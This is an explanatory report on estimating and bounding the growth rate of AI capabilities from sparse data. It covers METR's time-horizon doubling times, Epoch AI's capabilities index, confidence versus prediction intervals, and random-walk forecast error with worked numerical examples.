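# Estimating and bounding the growth rate of AI capabilities from sparse data

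## What is measured, and which quantities are uncertain

Forecasters of AI progress usually plot a capability measure, a number that ranks AI models by ability on one scale, against the models' release dates. They then draw a trend through the points and extend it to some level of interest. The trend has two main unknowns. Its growth rate is the average rise in the measure per unit of time, and its volatility is how much a year's progress typically differs from the average because of randomness. Forecasters often have to estimate both from a dozen or two models.

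The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It shows the time horizon of AI models, which is roughly the length of software task that a model can manage. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 and published three doubling times for the trend, each calculated from a different starting year. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, at about 5 hours and 20 minutes. The table extends each trend from that model to a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The doubling times are METR's, and the other columns follow by arithmetic.

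| Models counted from | Doubling time | Growth rate (natural log, per year) | Doublings per year | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.29 | 1.9 | mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.94 | 2.8 | end of 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.86 | 4.1 | end of 2027 |

The three trends include the same recent models and differ only in how far back they reach, yet the dates are two and a half years apart. Newer data have not removed the problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That rate falls between the two faster rows of the table.

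### Two capability measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

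A time horizon is based on how long tasks take a human expert, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, but the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

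The other widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The difficulty in combining them is that few models have taken all the same tests. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so that two students who sat different exams can still share a scale. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as if it were one question with a partial score. In the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*,

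expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The larger the slope, the faster the score rises with capability. ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model therefore needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

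The units of the ECI are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

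### Growth rate, doubling time and volatility

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiples, the same quantity makes a straight line. If H is the time horizon and t is time in years, then

ln H(t) = ln H(0) + g·t,

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.693/g. METR's 131 days is 0.358 of a year, so g is 0.693/0.358, or 1.94 a year. A growth rate of 1.94 multiplies the horizon by e^1.94, nearly sevenfold, every year.

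The ECI needs no logarithm because it already behaves like a log scale, with each extra point multiplying a model's odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Its growth rate is in points per year, and it has no doubling time of its own. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on an earlier scale that put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They also found that one unit on that scale goes with a rise of 3.69 in the natural log of the time horizon. Multiplying the two figures gives a growth rate of 2.03 a year for the horizon, or a doubling time of about four months.

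Whether growth looks steady depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons with item response theory, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on a logarithmic chart.

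Volatility is the standard deviation of the random part of progress over a unit of time. Suppose the horizon doubles 3 times a year on average, with a volatility of 1 doubling. If the random part follows a bell curve, the horizon will double between 2 and 4 times in about two years out of three, and 1 or 5 times in an occasional year.

### Why there are so few points

Most trend fits include only frontier models, here meaning models that scored higher than every earlier one when they were released. The aim is to track the best ability available, and a small, cheap model's score is little evidence of that. This filter keeps 17 of the 33 models in METR's first set of estimates and 11 of the 14 it re-estimated in January 2026. Even a major release can add no data point. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October 2026,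 while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place.

The remaining points carry less information than the same number of independent points would. Releases cluster in time, and two models released in the same week help to estimate the height of the trend line at that date but add almost nothing to the estimate of its slope. Many points also come from the same company. The seven models for which METR printed old and new estimates side by side were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so a single good idea or mistake can shift several points in the same direction.

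Tests also become less useful once models pass nearly everything in them, because they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Ho and colleagues note that this often happens within months. METR's January task set had only 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, and METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) attributes Claude Opus 4.6's range of 5 to 66 hours to how few of the tasks were too hard for it. New tests restore the ability to measure but introduce a break in the series.

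METR's time-horizon data omit some models because METR has limited staff and does not promise full coverage. At one point in 2026, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Companies also do not release some of their strongest models, which can change the estimated growth rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic that found AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. He adds that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have inferred a single jump rather than a lasting change in the growth rate.

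### Four layers of uncertainty

A forecast made from such a chart is uncertain for four reasons: error in each measurement, error in the estimated growth rate, future random variation, and doubt about the shape of the curve. Their effects change differently as the forecast extends further ahead.

Measurement error is the gap between a model's score and the ability the score should reflect. For time horizons, it has typically been a factor of two either way, according to a METR note by one of the original paper's main authors. An error of that size in the starting point is one doubling, so at 131 days per doubling it moves a forecast date by about four months, whether the target is near or far.

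An error in the growth rate compounds over time. METR's 95% range for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days per doubling, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year. After four years that becomes 9.1 to 13.6 doublings, and the horizon at the top of the range is more than twenty times the horizon at the bottom. The growth rate is unaffected by errors that change every model's horizon by the same factor, such as making every horizon twice too long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

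Even a forecaster who knew the exact growth rate would face random variation in future progress. For example, a training method may work better than expected, or a release may slip by six months. Volatility measures this variation, and it is hard to estimate because the scatter of past points around a trend line also includes measurement error.

Uncertainty about the shape of the curve is the hardest to quantify. A straight line on a log chart assumes a constant doubling time, but progress might instead be superexponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking, or it might level off. METR's 2025 paper compared a few shapes and found that an exponential fitted far better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve, but several shapes can fit past data and diverge soon after. The METR note gives an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model has a parameter for how strongly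 superexponential the growth is. Existing data hardly constrain this parameter, and changing it could move the arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

A published range often covers only one of these layers. METR's range of 107 to 161 days excludes both the 196 days of the longer trend and the 89 days of the shorter one, because it is calculated for a fixed starting year and a straight-line trend.

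### Three kinds of interval

METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days. METR computed it with a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data, in this case the tasks. If METR repeatedly drew a new set of tasks and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true doubling time. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

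A credible interval does support that kind of statement, but it requires an extra assumption, called a prior. This is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, which the analyst then updates with the data to get a posterior distribution. A 90% credible interval of 165 to 173 for a model's ECI would mean that, given the statistical model and the prior, the score has a 90% chance of lying between those numbers. Epoch AI switched the ECI to this method in November 2026, with a prior that treats all capabilities within a very wide band as equally likely. The change lets it estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, which is 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

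Most readers of a forecast want a prediction interval, a range for a future observation. Suppose the estimated growth rate is 3 doublings a year, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.3, and the volatility is 1. The 95% confidence interval for the growth rate is 2.4 to 3.6. The prediction interval for next year's progress must also include the volatility, so the combined spread is √(0.3² + 1²), about 1.04, and the interval is roughly 1 to 5 doublings. Over four years, the growth-rate error adds up to 1.2 doublings, while the random variation grows only to 2 if the years are independent, because good and bad years partly cancel. Volatility therefore causes most of the uncertainty in short forecasts, and the growth-rate error matters more in longer ones. Forecasters can check whether their prediction intervals are wide enough by running a backtest, in which they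 forecast from past data only and compare the forecast with what followed. The share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals is the coverage.

### From a range of growth rates to a range of dates

The time to reach a target is the number of doublings remaining divided by the number of doublings per year, so a symmetric range of growth rates gives an asymmetric range of times. If a target is 8 doublings away and growth is 2 to 4 doublings a year, the target is 2 to 4 years away. The midpoint of 3 doublings a year gives 2.7 years, so the range extends 0.7 years earlier and 1.3 years later.

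The midpoint of a range depends on the units. Growth of 2 to 4 doublings a year is the same as a doubling time of 3 to 6 months. For a target 8 doublings away, the midpoint of the growth rates, 3 doublings a year, gives a wait of 2.7 years, while the midpoint of the doubling times, 4.5 months, gives 3 years. If every growth rate between 2 and 4 is equally likely, the median wait is 2.7 years and the mean is 2.8, because slow growth adds more time than fast growth saves. This effect becomes severe when the range of growth rates comes close to zero. At half a doubling a year the target is 16 years away, and if zero growth is possible, the wait has no upper limit.

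### Five ways to estimate the trend

Straight-line extrapolation fits a line to the scores of recent frontier models, on a log scale where the measure needs one, and extends it at the same slope. Random-walk models treat progress as a series of random steps and estimate the average step, called the drift, and the spread of the steps. Bayesian modellers combine the few data points with a prior and report a posterior for the growth rate, the volatility or the date a target is reached. Causal models start from the supposed drivers of progress, such as computing power and research effort, and their builders set many of the parameters by judgement. To compute robust bounds, a forecaster lists the models or parameter values that seem possible and reports the lowest and highest answers they give, without choosing a single probability distribution. If the forecaster assumes only that growth lies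 between 2 and 4 doublings a year, the bounds on the time to reach a target 8 doublings away are 2 and 4 years, with no estimate of which times in between are more likely.

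## Extending a straight line through recent frontier models

Straight-line extrapolation is the simplest of the five approaches. The line has two parameters, a height and a growth rate, and the method assumes only that the average growth rate will stay the same in the future. Anyone can read next year's prediction off the line and check it later.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defends fitting a straight line partly because there was so little data. The trend covered 11 frontier models from six years, and a straight line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the log of the horizon (an R² of 0.96). METR considered more flexible curves but expected them to overfit, following the noise in the points and forecasting worse. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it always fits the past at least as well, and with 11 points a slightly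 better fit is little reason to prefer it. A logistic curve grows exponentially before levelling off, so its early part looks just like an exponential, and METR warns that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

Growth has also been roughly steady on other measures. Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks using a method that ignores release dates, yet the resulting frontier scores rise roughly in a straight line over time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to the WeirdML benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. Its horizons are much longer than METR's (14.5 hours for GPT-5, against METR's revised 3.6 hours), but its doubling time is similar to the 131 days that METR estimated for models since 2023.

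This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because they cover many of the same models and a burst of progress would raise all of them together. The R² of 0.96 also doesn't rule out a gently bending curve. The horizon doubled about ten times in those six years, and with that much growth the R² can be 0.96 even when the points typically fall about 0.6 of a doubling from the line, or a factor of 1.5 either way.

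### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first measures how long tasks take people. For its 2025 paper, it assembled about 170 tasks, ranging from one-second decisions to software projects of around 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at them, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's staff did the shortest tasks, and outside contractors did the rest, with bonuses for success and speed. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which they found predicted AI success better than the ordinary average. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

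Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. The next step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, L:

p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β)

H is the model's 50% time horizon, since p is one half when L equals H. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits H and β separately for each model. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so nine crossword puzzles count as much as three unrelated tasks.

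The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states the general formula:

horizon at success rate p = H · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which puts its β close to 1. When β is 1, the odds of success are H/L, so the curve gives the model a 33% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

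METR then plots each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a line by ordinary least squares, the method that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points:

ln Hᵢ = a + g·tᵢ + eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, a is the height of the line, g is the growth rate and eᵢ is the model's distance from the line. The estimate of the growth rate is

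g = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(ln Hᵢ − m) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date and m is the average of the ln Hᵢ. Because each point's influence grows with its distance from the average date, the oldest and newest models do most to set the slope.

In the last step, METR runs a bootstrap at three levels. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, recomputes the horizons, and refits the line. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times forms the confidence interval.

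This interval is narrower than you would expect from the error bars on individual models. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a sample of tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's measured horizon but barely changes the slope. METR's researchers were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

### Successive estimates from METR

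In March 2025, METR's researchers estimated that the time horizon of models from 2019 onwards had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. This is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

The researchers also had a partial test of the line. They first used only models from 2023 and 2024, because their shortest tasks took a person about a minute and earlier models failed them all. The doubling time in this first trend was about six months. They then wrote 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, without looking at how AI models did on them, and tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks. The doubling time for the full six years was within 11% of the 191 days they found for 2023 to 2025 without the short tasks.

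"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" forecasts when the 50% horizon will reach one month of work, counted as 167 hours. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short. At 218 days per doubling, the horizon would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be only 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

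The researchers then tested how much the date depended on their data. They perturbed the data 10,000 times for each source of error and recomputed the date each time. The sources were the choice of tasks, runs and models, the weighting and fitting settings, and random error in the human times. With all these sources combined, the 80% range ran from late 2028 to early 2031. The choice of tasks and random variation between runs contributed most of the spread. The researchers added that most of their uncertainty was about things this calculation left out, namely whether the trend would change and whether results on their tasks carry over to real work.

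They also reported a faster trend since 2024, with a doubling time of about 104 days. If that trend continued, half the probability for one-month AI would fall in 2027 and early 2028. They had much less confidence in this trend because it rested on six models and was hard to distinguish from noise.

In January 2026, METR repeated the exercise with more tasks and more recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times in days for both the old and new task sets, with 95% intervals for three of the six:

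| Models counted from | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Changing the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, which raised the growth rate by 26%. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. These numbers predate a correction in March 2026, when METR removed an unintended penalty from its curve fitting.

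The revision weakened the 2025 argument that recent models and the longer record share one growth rate. The two doubling times had differed by 11%, but by January 2026 the long-run doubling time was 50% longer than the one since 2023.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. This rate is just inside the January interval for models since 2023. The best public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks. If the horizon grew from there at this rate, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027, more than a year before the early end of the 2025 range.

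### Epoch AI's line

Epoch AI's researchers applied the same method to the scale behind the ECI. Ho and colleagues found growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In December 2025 they extended the line to October 2028, where it reached a score of about 4.4. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so the forecast amounted to two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in three years.

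A score of 4.4 means little without a translation, so they converted it to a time horizon with a formula fitted to METR's data:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

where C is the score. They reported a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval match the formula only if a week has 168 hours, so 2.6 weeks is about 440 hours of work and 30 weeks is about 5,000. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than two years for the longer task. The central figure corresponds to a score of about 4.5, and a score of exactly 4.4 gives about 11 weeks. Small differences on Epoch AI's scale become large ones in hours: a growth rate uncertain by about 20% either way produced a range of horizons more than elevenfold wide.

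Ho and colleagues also tested the forecast retrospectively. They drew the line using only models released by the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They attributed the gap to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which OpenAI introduced that month with o1-preview. Every model that set a record on their scale after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

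They had picked that date as the most pessimistic one, just before a major change in method, so a small miss is some evidence for the line. But this is one forecast over one year, which gives an error in the growth rate little time to build up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found faster growth on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics.

### Choices that move the answer

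The start date usually matters most. The standard error of the growth rate is

SE(g) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line. A longer record makes the sum in the denominator larger in two ways, by adding points and by spreading them out. Take the scatter of 0.6 of a doubling from METR's long-run fit. With 11 models spaced evenly over six years, the standard error is about 0.1 doublings a year. With six models over one year, it is about 0.7.

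METR's faster trend in the 2025 paper was close to the second case. Its doubling time of 104 days equals 3.5 doublings a year, and the range within two standard errors is roughly 2.1 to 4.9, or a doubling time between 75 and 175 days. The long-run rate of 1.7 doublings a year is only a little below that range, which is consistent with METR's own caution about the trend.

Starting the fit early therefore gives a precise estimate of an average that may no longer apply, while starting late gives a noisy estimate of the current pace. A forecaster who starts in 2024 also assumes that something changed around then and that the change will last. METR's researchers suggested that the cause might be the use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models better at long sequences of actions. They thought this more likely to speed up growth than slow it, but it could also have been a one-time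 gain. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's estimate in November 2026 was still tenfold a year.

Forecasters must also decide which models to include and how much weight to give each one. METR published its original horizons for ten models released between February and November 2025, seven of which set a record. Fitting a line to them in different ways gives these doubling times:

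| Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Seven record-setting models, equal weights | 147 days |
| All ten models, equal weights | 150 days |
| Seven record-setting models, more weight on the more precise horizons | 159 days |
| Record-setting models without the first (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 161 days |
| Record-setting models without the last (Claude Opus 4.5) | 179 days |

Adding the three weaker models barely changes the result here, because they fall in the middle of the period, where points have little influence on the slope. Including weaker models would matter more if companies released many more small, cheap models in later years, since these would lower the recent end of the line. Restricting the fit to record-setters introduces a different bias. A model is included only if its measured score beats all earlier ones, which tends to select models whose scores were overestimated,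 and one lucky score can keep the next few models out. If the overestimate is about the same size throughout the period, it raises the line without changing its slope.

Weights matter because the newest models usually have the least certain horizons. On the original tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 28 to 94. Weighting each model by its precision therefore gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about four times as much influence as Claude Opus 4.5, which lengthens the doubling time. Equal weights make the estimate respond more to a recent change in growth, but also to a fluke in the latest release. For the 2019–2025 data, METR's researchers found that weighting models or tasks differently made little difference. A short recent window is more sensitive, and removing Claude Opus 4.5 alone adds a month to the doubling time.

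### What the bootstrap leaves out

METR's bootstrap varies the tasks and attempts but keeps the models, their release dates and their true abilities fixed. If METR could test every model on 100,000 suitable tasks, the interval would shrink almost to nothing, but we would know little more about how fast companies will improve their models next year.

The headline interval of 171 to 249 days is therefore too narrow to serve as a prediction interval. In early 2026, a METR researcher noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 pace implied a longest horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of that year. By November, METR had measured 27 hours, though on different tasks. The interval described the past trend as measured on METR's tasks, and drawing new tasks from the same pool could not have revealed that the pace would increase.

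The sensitivity analysis in the 2025 paper also resampled the models. This helps show how much the slope depends on a few releases, but it treats each model as an independent draw from around one fixed line. Resampling can include GPT-4 twice and leave out o1, but it can't simulate companies discovering reasoning models two years later, which would have made every subsequent model weaker.

The same difficulty affects the standard error formula above, which assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of its neighbors'. New models build on the methods and data of earlier ones, so a model above the line is likely to have successors above it too. The formula therefore underestimates the true error. To put a range around a forecast, a forecaster has to make assumptions about how much progress varies from one period to the next and whether a lead over the trend persists.

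## Progress as a random walk with uncertain growth and volatility

Suppose a new AI model scores a doubling above the trend line. A forecaster who trusts the line expects next year's models to fall back to it. A forecaster who treats progress as a random walk expects the lead to last, and starts next year's forecast from the new model's score. The random-walk view makes sense when the lead comes from a better training method, because companies keep using and building on the method. It makes less sense when the high score was due to chance.

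Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wrote down both views as equations. They worked with the logarithm of a technology's cost, but the same equations apply to the logarithm of a capability measure, y, in period t:

fixed line: y_t = y_0 + g·t + e_t

random walk with drift: y_t = y_(t−1) + g + n_t

In both equations g is the growth rate, which is the drift of the random walk. On the fixed line, e_t is a temporary deviation that affects one point and then disappears. In the random walk, n_t is a random change, or shock, that carries over into every later value. Adding up the steps from the start makes the difference plain:

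y_t = y_0 + g·t + (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t)

The trend is the same as before, but the shocks pile up. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of one period's shock.

Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model predicted technology costs more accurately on average, especially over short periods. They could not settle the question with standard statistical tests because those tests need much longer series than the 15 or 20 points typical of their data. AI trends have about as few data points.

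### How the error grows with distance

Suppose a forecaster has observed m changes in y, which takes m + 1 points. The estimated growth rate, ĝ, is the average change. The forecast for τ periods ahead starts at the latest point and adds ĝ for each period, so the forecast error is

error = τ(g − ĝ) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

The term τ(g − ĝ) is doubt about growth, and the sum in brackets is future randomness.

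If the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the variance of the error takes three steps to derive:

1. The sum of τ future shocks has a variance of σ²τ.
2. The average of m past shocks has a variance of σ²/m. Multiplying that average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives σ²τ²/m.
3. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up.

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

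Future randomness contributes τ and uncertainty about the growth rate contributes τ²/m. The two are equal when τ = m, which is when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, from how much the observed changes d_i differ from their average:

σ̂² = Σ(d_i − ĝ)² / (m − 1)

The error divided by σ√(τ + τ²/m) follows a standard normal distribution. Replacing σ with its estimate σ̂ adds a second source of randomness, since σ̂ also varies from sample to sample. The ratio (m − 1)σ̂²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, because the m deviations must sum to zero, so only m − 1 of them can vary freely. A standard normal variable divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom follows Student's t distribution, so the error divided by σ̂√(τ + τ²/m) follows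 a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Student's t has fatter tails than the bell curve to allow for the fact that a short record can make progress look steadier than it is. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way under a bell curve. Under Student's t, it extends 2.36 with eight observed changes and 3.18 with four.

### Eight quarters of progress

Suppose the longest time horizon of any AI model grew by the following numbers of doublings in eight successive quarters:

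0.4, 1.4, 2.2, 0, 0.6, 1.0, 2.0, 0.4

These numbers are invented. They average 1 doubling a quarter, which is close to METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024, and their standard deviation is 0.8.

The standard error of the growth rate is 0.8/√8, or 0.28. Multiplying by 2.36 gives 0.67, so the 95% range for growth is 0.33 to 1.67 doublings a quarter, or a doubling time of 1.8 to 9 months. The horizon grows 2.5-fold in a year at the slow end and about 100-fold at the fast end.

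The volatility is just as uncertain. The estimate is 0.8 doublings a quarter, and the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.63, which extends further above the estimate than below it.

For a forecast one year ahead, τ is 4 and m is 8. The standard deviation of the error is 0.8 × √(4 + 16/8), or 1.96. Multiplying by 2.36 gives 4.6, so the forecast is 4 ± 4.6 doublings. The table shows the same calculation for other distances, in doublings.

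| Distance | Central forecast | Standard deviation from future randomness | Standard deviation from doubt about growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.6 to 8.6 |
| 2 years | 8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 to 15.6 |
| 4 years | 16 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 to 29.1 |

The median forecast for one year is a 16-fold increase in the horizon. The average would be much higher, because a few very fast outcomes dominate it. Even with a bell curve in place of Student's t, the average would be about a 40-fold increase. Farmer and Lafond also forecast the median for this reason.

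The same formula gives the chance that AI is past a target by a certain date. If the target is 8 doublings away, the chance is about 4% after one year, 50% after two years and 90% after four.

A straight line fitted to the same nine points looks much more certain. Its slope is 1.03 doublings a quarter, and its R² is 0.97, about the same as for METR's first trend. The points scatter around it by only about 0.5 of a doubling. Even if the scatter were the full 0.8, the standard error of the slope would be 0.8/√60, or 0.10, compared with the random walk's 0.28. (The 60 is the sum of the squared distances of the nine dates from their average.) With that scatter, the line's forecast range is ±2.8 doublings at one year and ±5.3 at four, compared with ±4.6 and ±13.1 for the random walk. A high R² doesn't justify a narrow forecast, because a random walk with steady drift also stays close to a straight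 line for a while.

### Why more models do not pin down growth

The estimated growth rate is the average of the changes, and when a forecaster adds up the changes, every point in the middle cancels out:

ĝ = [(y_1 − y_0) + (y_2 − y_1) + … + (y_m − y_(m−1))] / m = (y_m − y_0) / m

The growth estimate depends only on the first and last points. In the example, the horizon rose by 8 doublings in 8 quarters, so the estimate is 1 doubling a quarter, whatever happened in between.

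Suppose AI companies had released three times as many models, so that the forecaster had 24 monthly changes instead of 8 quarterly ones. The standard deviation of a monthly change would be 0.8/√3, or 0.46. The standard error of monthly growth would be 0.46/√24, or 0.094, which is 0.28 a quarter, as before. But the range for volatility would narrow from 0.53–1.63 to 0.62–1.12. The 95% range for growth would shrink slightly, to 0.41–1.59, but only because better knowledge of the volatility lowers the multiplier from 2.36 to 2.07. However many models came out in those two years, the range for growth could not get narrower than about 0.45 to 1.55.

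A longer period reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as long, or eight years of data. Estimating the growth rate to within 10% either way would take 64 years of data, with the growth rate and volatility unchanged throughout.

Investors have the same problem with stocks. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that past returns give a much more accurate estimate of the market's variance than of its average return. He wrote that estimating the average accurately would take a very long history even if it never changed, and that a changing average is harder still to estimate. Jacquier (2013) said in a talk on long-term returns that more frequent sampling makes the volatility estimate more precise, but only a longer calendar span does so for the mean.

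The same calculation can be done for real AI models, such as GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had one of about 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025. That is 6.3 doublings in 2.7 years, or 2.3 a year, which is one about every 156 days. If the volatility was 1 doubling a year, the standard error of the growth rate is 1/√2.7, or 0.61 doublings a year. Two standard errors either way give a doubling time of about 100 to 325 days. METR's interval for the same period, 107 to 161 days, is much narrower because its bootstrap leaves out this volatility.

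If progress follows a fixed line, each new model is another independent reading of the same trend, so every release makes the slope more certain. How much we can learn about the growth rate from a dozen releases in one year therefore depends on whether a fixed line or a random walk is closer to the truth.

### Tests on 53 technologies

One short series yields too few independent forecasts to test an error formula. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that many technologies follow the same kind of random walk, each with its own drift and volatility. Dividing each forecast error by the technology's estimated volatility puts the errors on one scale, so a forecaster can pool them.

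Their data came mainly from a Santa Fe Institute database of yearly costs. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These ranged from milk, which got about 2% cheaper a year, to DNA sequencing, which got about 57% cheaper a year. They also included transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals.

Farmer and Lafond then ran a backtest. For each technology, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five changes leading up to a past year, then forecast the cost in every later year on record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so ordinary significance tests would have been misleading. Instead, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same size and overlaps, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

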